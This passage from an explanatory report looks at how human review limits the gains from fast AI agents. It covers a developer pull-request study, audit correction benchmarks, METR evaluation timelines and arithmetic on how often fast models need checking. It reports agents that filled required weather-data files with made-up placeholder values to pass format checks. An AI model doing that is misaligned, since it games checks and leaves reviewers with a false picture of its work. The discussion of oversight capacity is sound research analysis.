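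The expert also has to write the request. In the building-engineering tests, contributors first described each project as they might to a colleague, and agents met every requirement in 5% of attempts. Often the engineering was reasonable but the files were in the wrong form. The success rate on the same tasks rose to 76% after the contributors answered a language model's questions about missing details, which took them a median of 65 minutes. A nine-minute attempt at an eight-hour project is 53 times as fast as the engineer, but including 65 minutes of preparation reduces that to 6.5 times, without counting the time needed to check the result. A clear request can be worth the effort if a company reuses it for many similar projects.

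Giving a model the whole job can slow a person down. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those without it, while those who handed over the whole process were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the output. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from about three people. Only about a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI tools, and a quarter of those involved full automation. Wang and colleagues also suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over everything.

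### When human review becomes the limit

When models write quickly, finished drafts can pile up waiting for people to check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

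The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, active developers were submitting an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Not all of the increase was due to AI, which He and colleagues estimate multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

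Reviewers did not keep up.

| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

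The load per reviewer doubled. The first and third rows together imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion, after allowing for size, author and month. The company applied the labels itself, and AI may have written the more complicated changes, so AI authorship did not necessarily cause the delay.

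The company got around the limit mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow a change written by AI. But these are coarse measures that can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending on it.

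The developers' output rose because AI wrote more of the code, and He and colleagues did not test what faster token generation would add. If the review queue was already growing, a model that finished each change in one minute instead of ten would mainly lengthen the queue. Faster generation could help if the company also used it to review code automatically or to fix problems before a person looked at the code.

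Automated review works better on some jobs than on others. *FinancialAuditBench* had models correct completed audit papers that might contain errors. Claude Opus 5.5 made the largest improvement, raising the share of papers that passed a strict test from 29% to 62%. More than a third still failed, and some papers scored lower after a model had corrected them.

In the building-engineering tests, nine attempts at a weather-data task filled the required files with made-up placeholder values. The files passed the format checks and earned half marks. A reviewer who checked only that the files were complete would have accepted them.

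METR, which studies fast agents, faces the same limit in its own work. Its roughly 1,000 test runs for a new model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment and tasks break and several people check suspicious runs before METR accepts the results.

### How often a fast model needs oversight

Steinhardt expected limits on oversight to hold back much of GPT2030's effect. He guessed that the model would do several days' worth of human work between checks, which would take it several hours at 5 times human speed. If the model ran 25 times faster without becoming more reliable, it would need checking 25 times as often.

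Suppose it can do three eight-hour days of human work between checks, and each check takes a person an hour.

| Speed of the model | Time between checks | Time including a one-hour check | Overall speed relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 4.8 hours | 5.8 hours | 4.1 |
| 125 times human speed | 11.5 minutes | 71.5 minutes | 20 |

The faster model writes 25 times as fast but finishes checked work only 4.9 times as fast, because it spends 84% of its time waiting for checks. One person could look after about five copies of the slower model, restarting each after its check, but could not keep even one copy of the faster model busy. With either model, one reviewer working without a break would produce three days of checked work per hour. Faster generation would shorten the wait for each job without increasing the reviewer's total output.

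If a program could do the checking in one minute instead of an hour, the faster model would finish checked work 23 times as fast as the slower one, close to the full factor of 25. Steinhardt's example of mathematics fits this case best, provided the model writes its proofs in a form that a program can verify. A program can rarely check an office report, so a person still has to read it.
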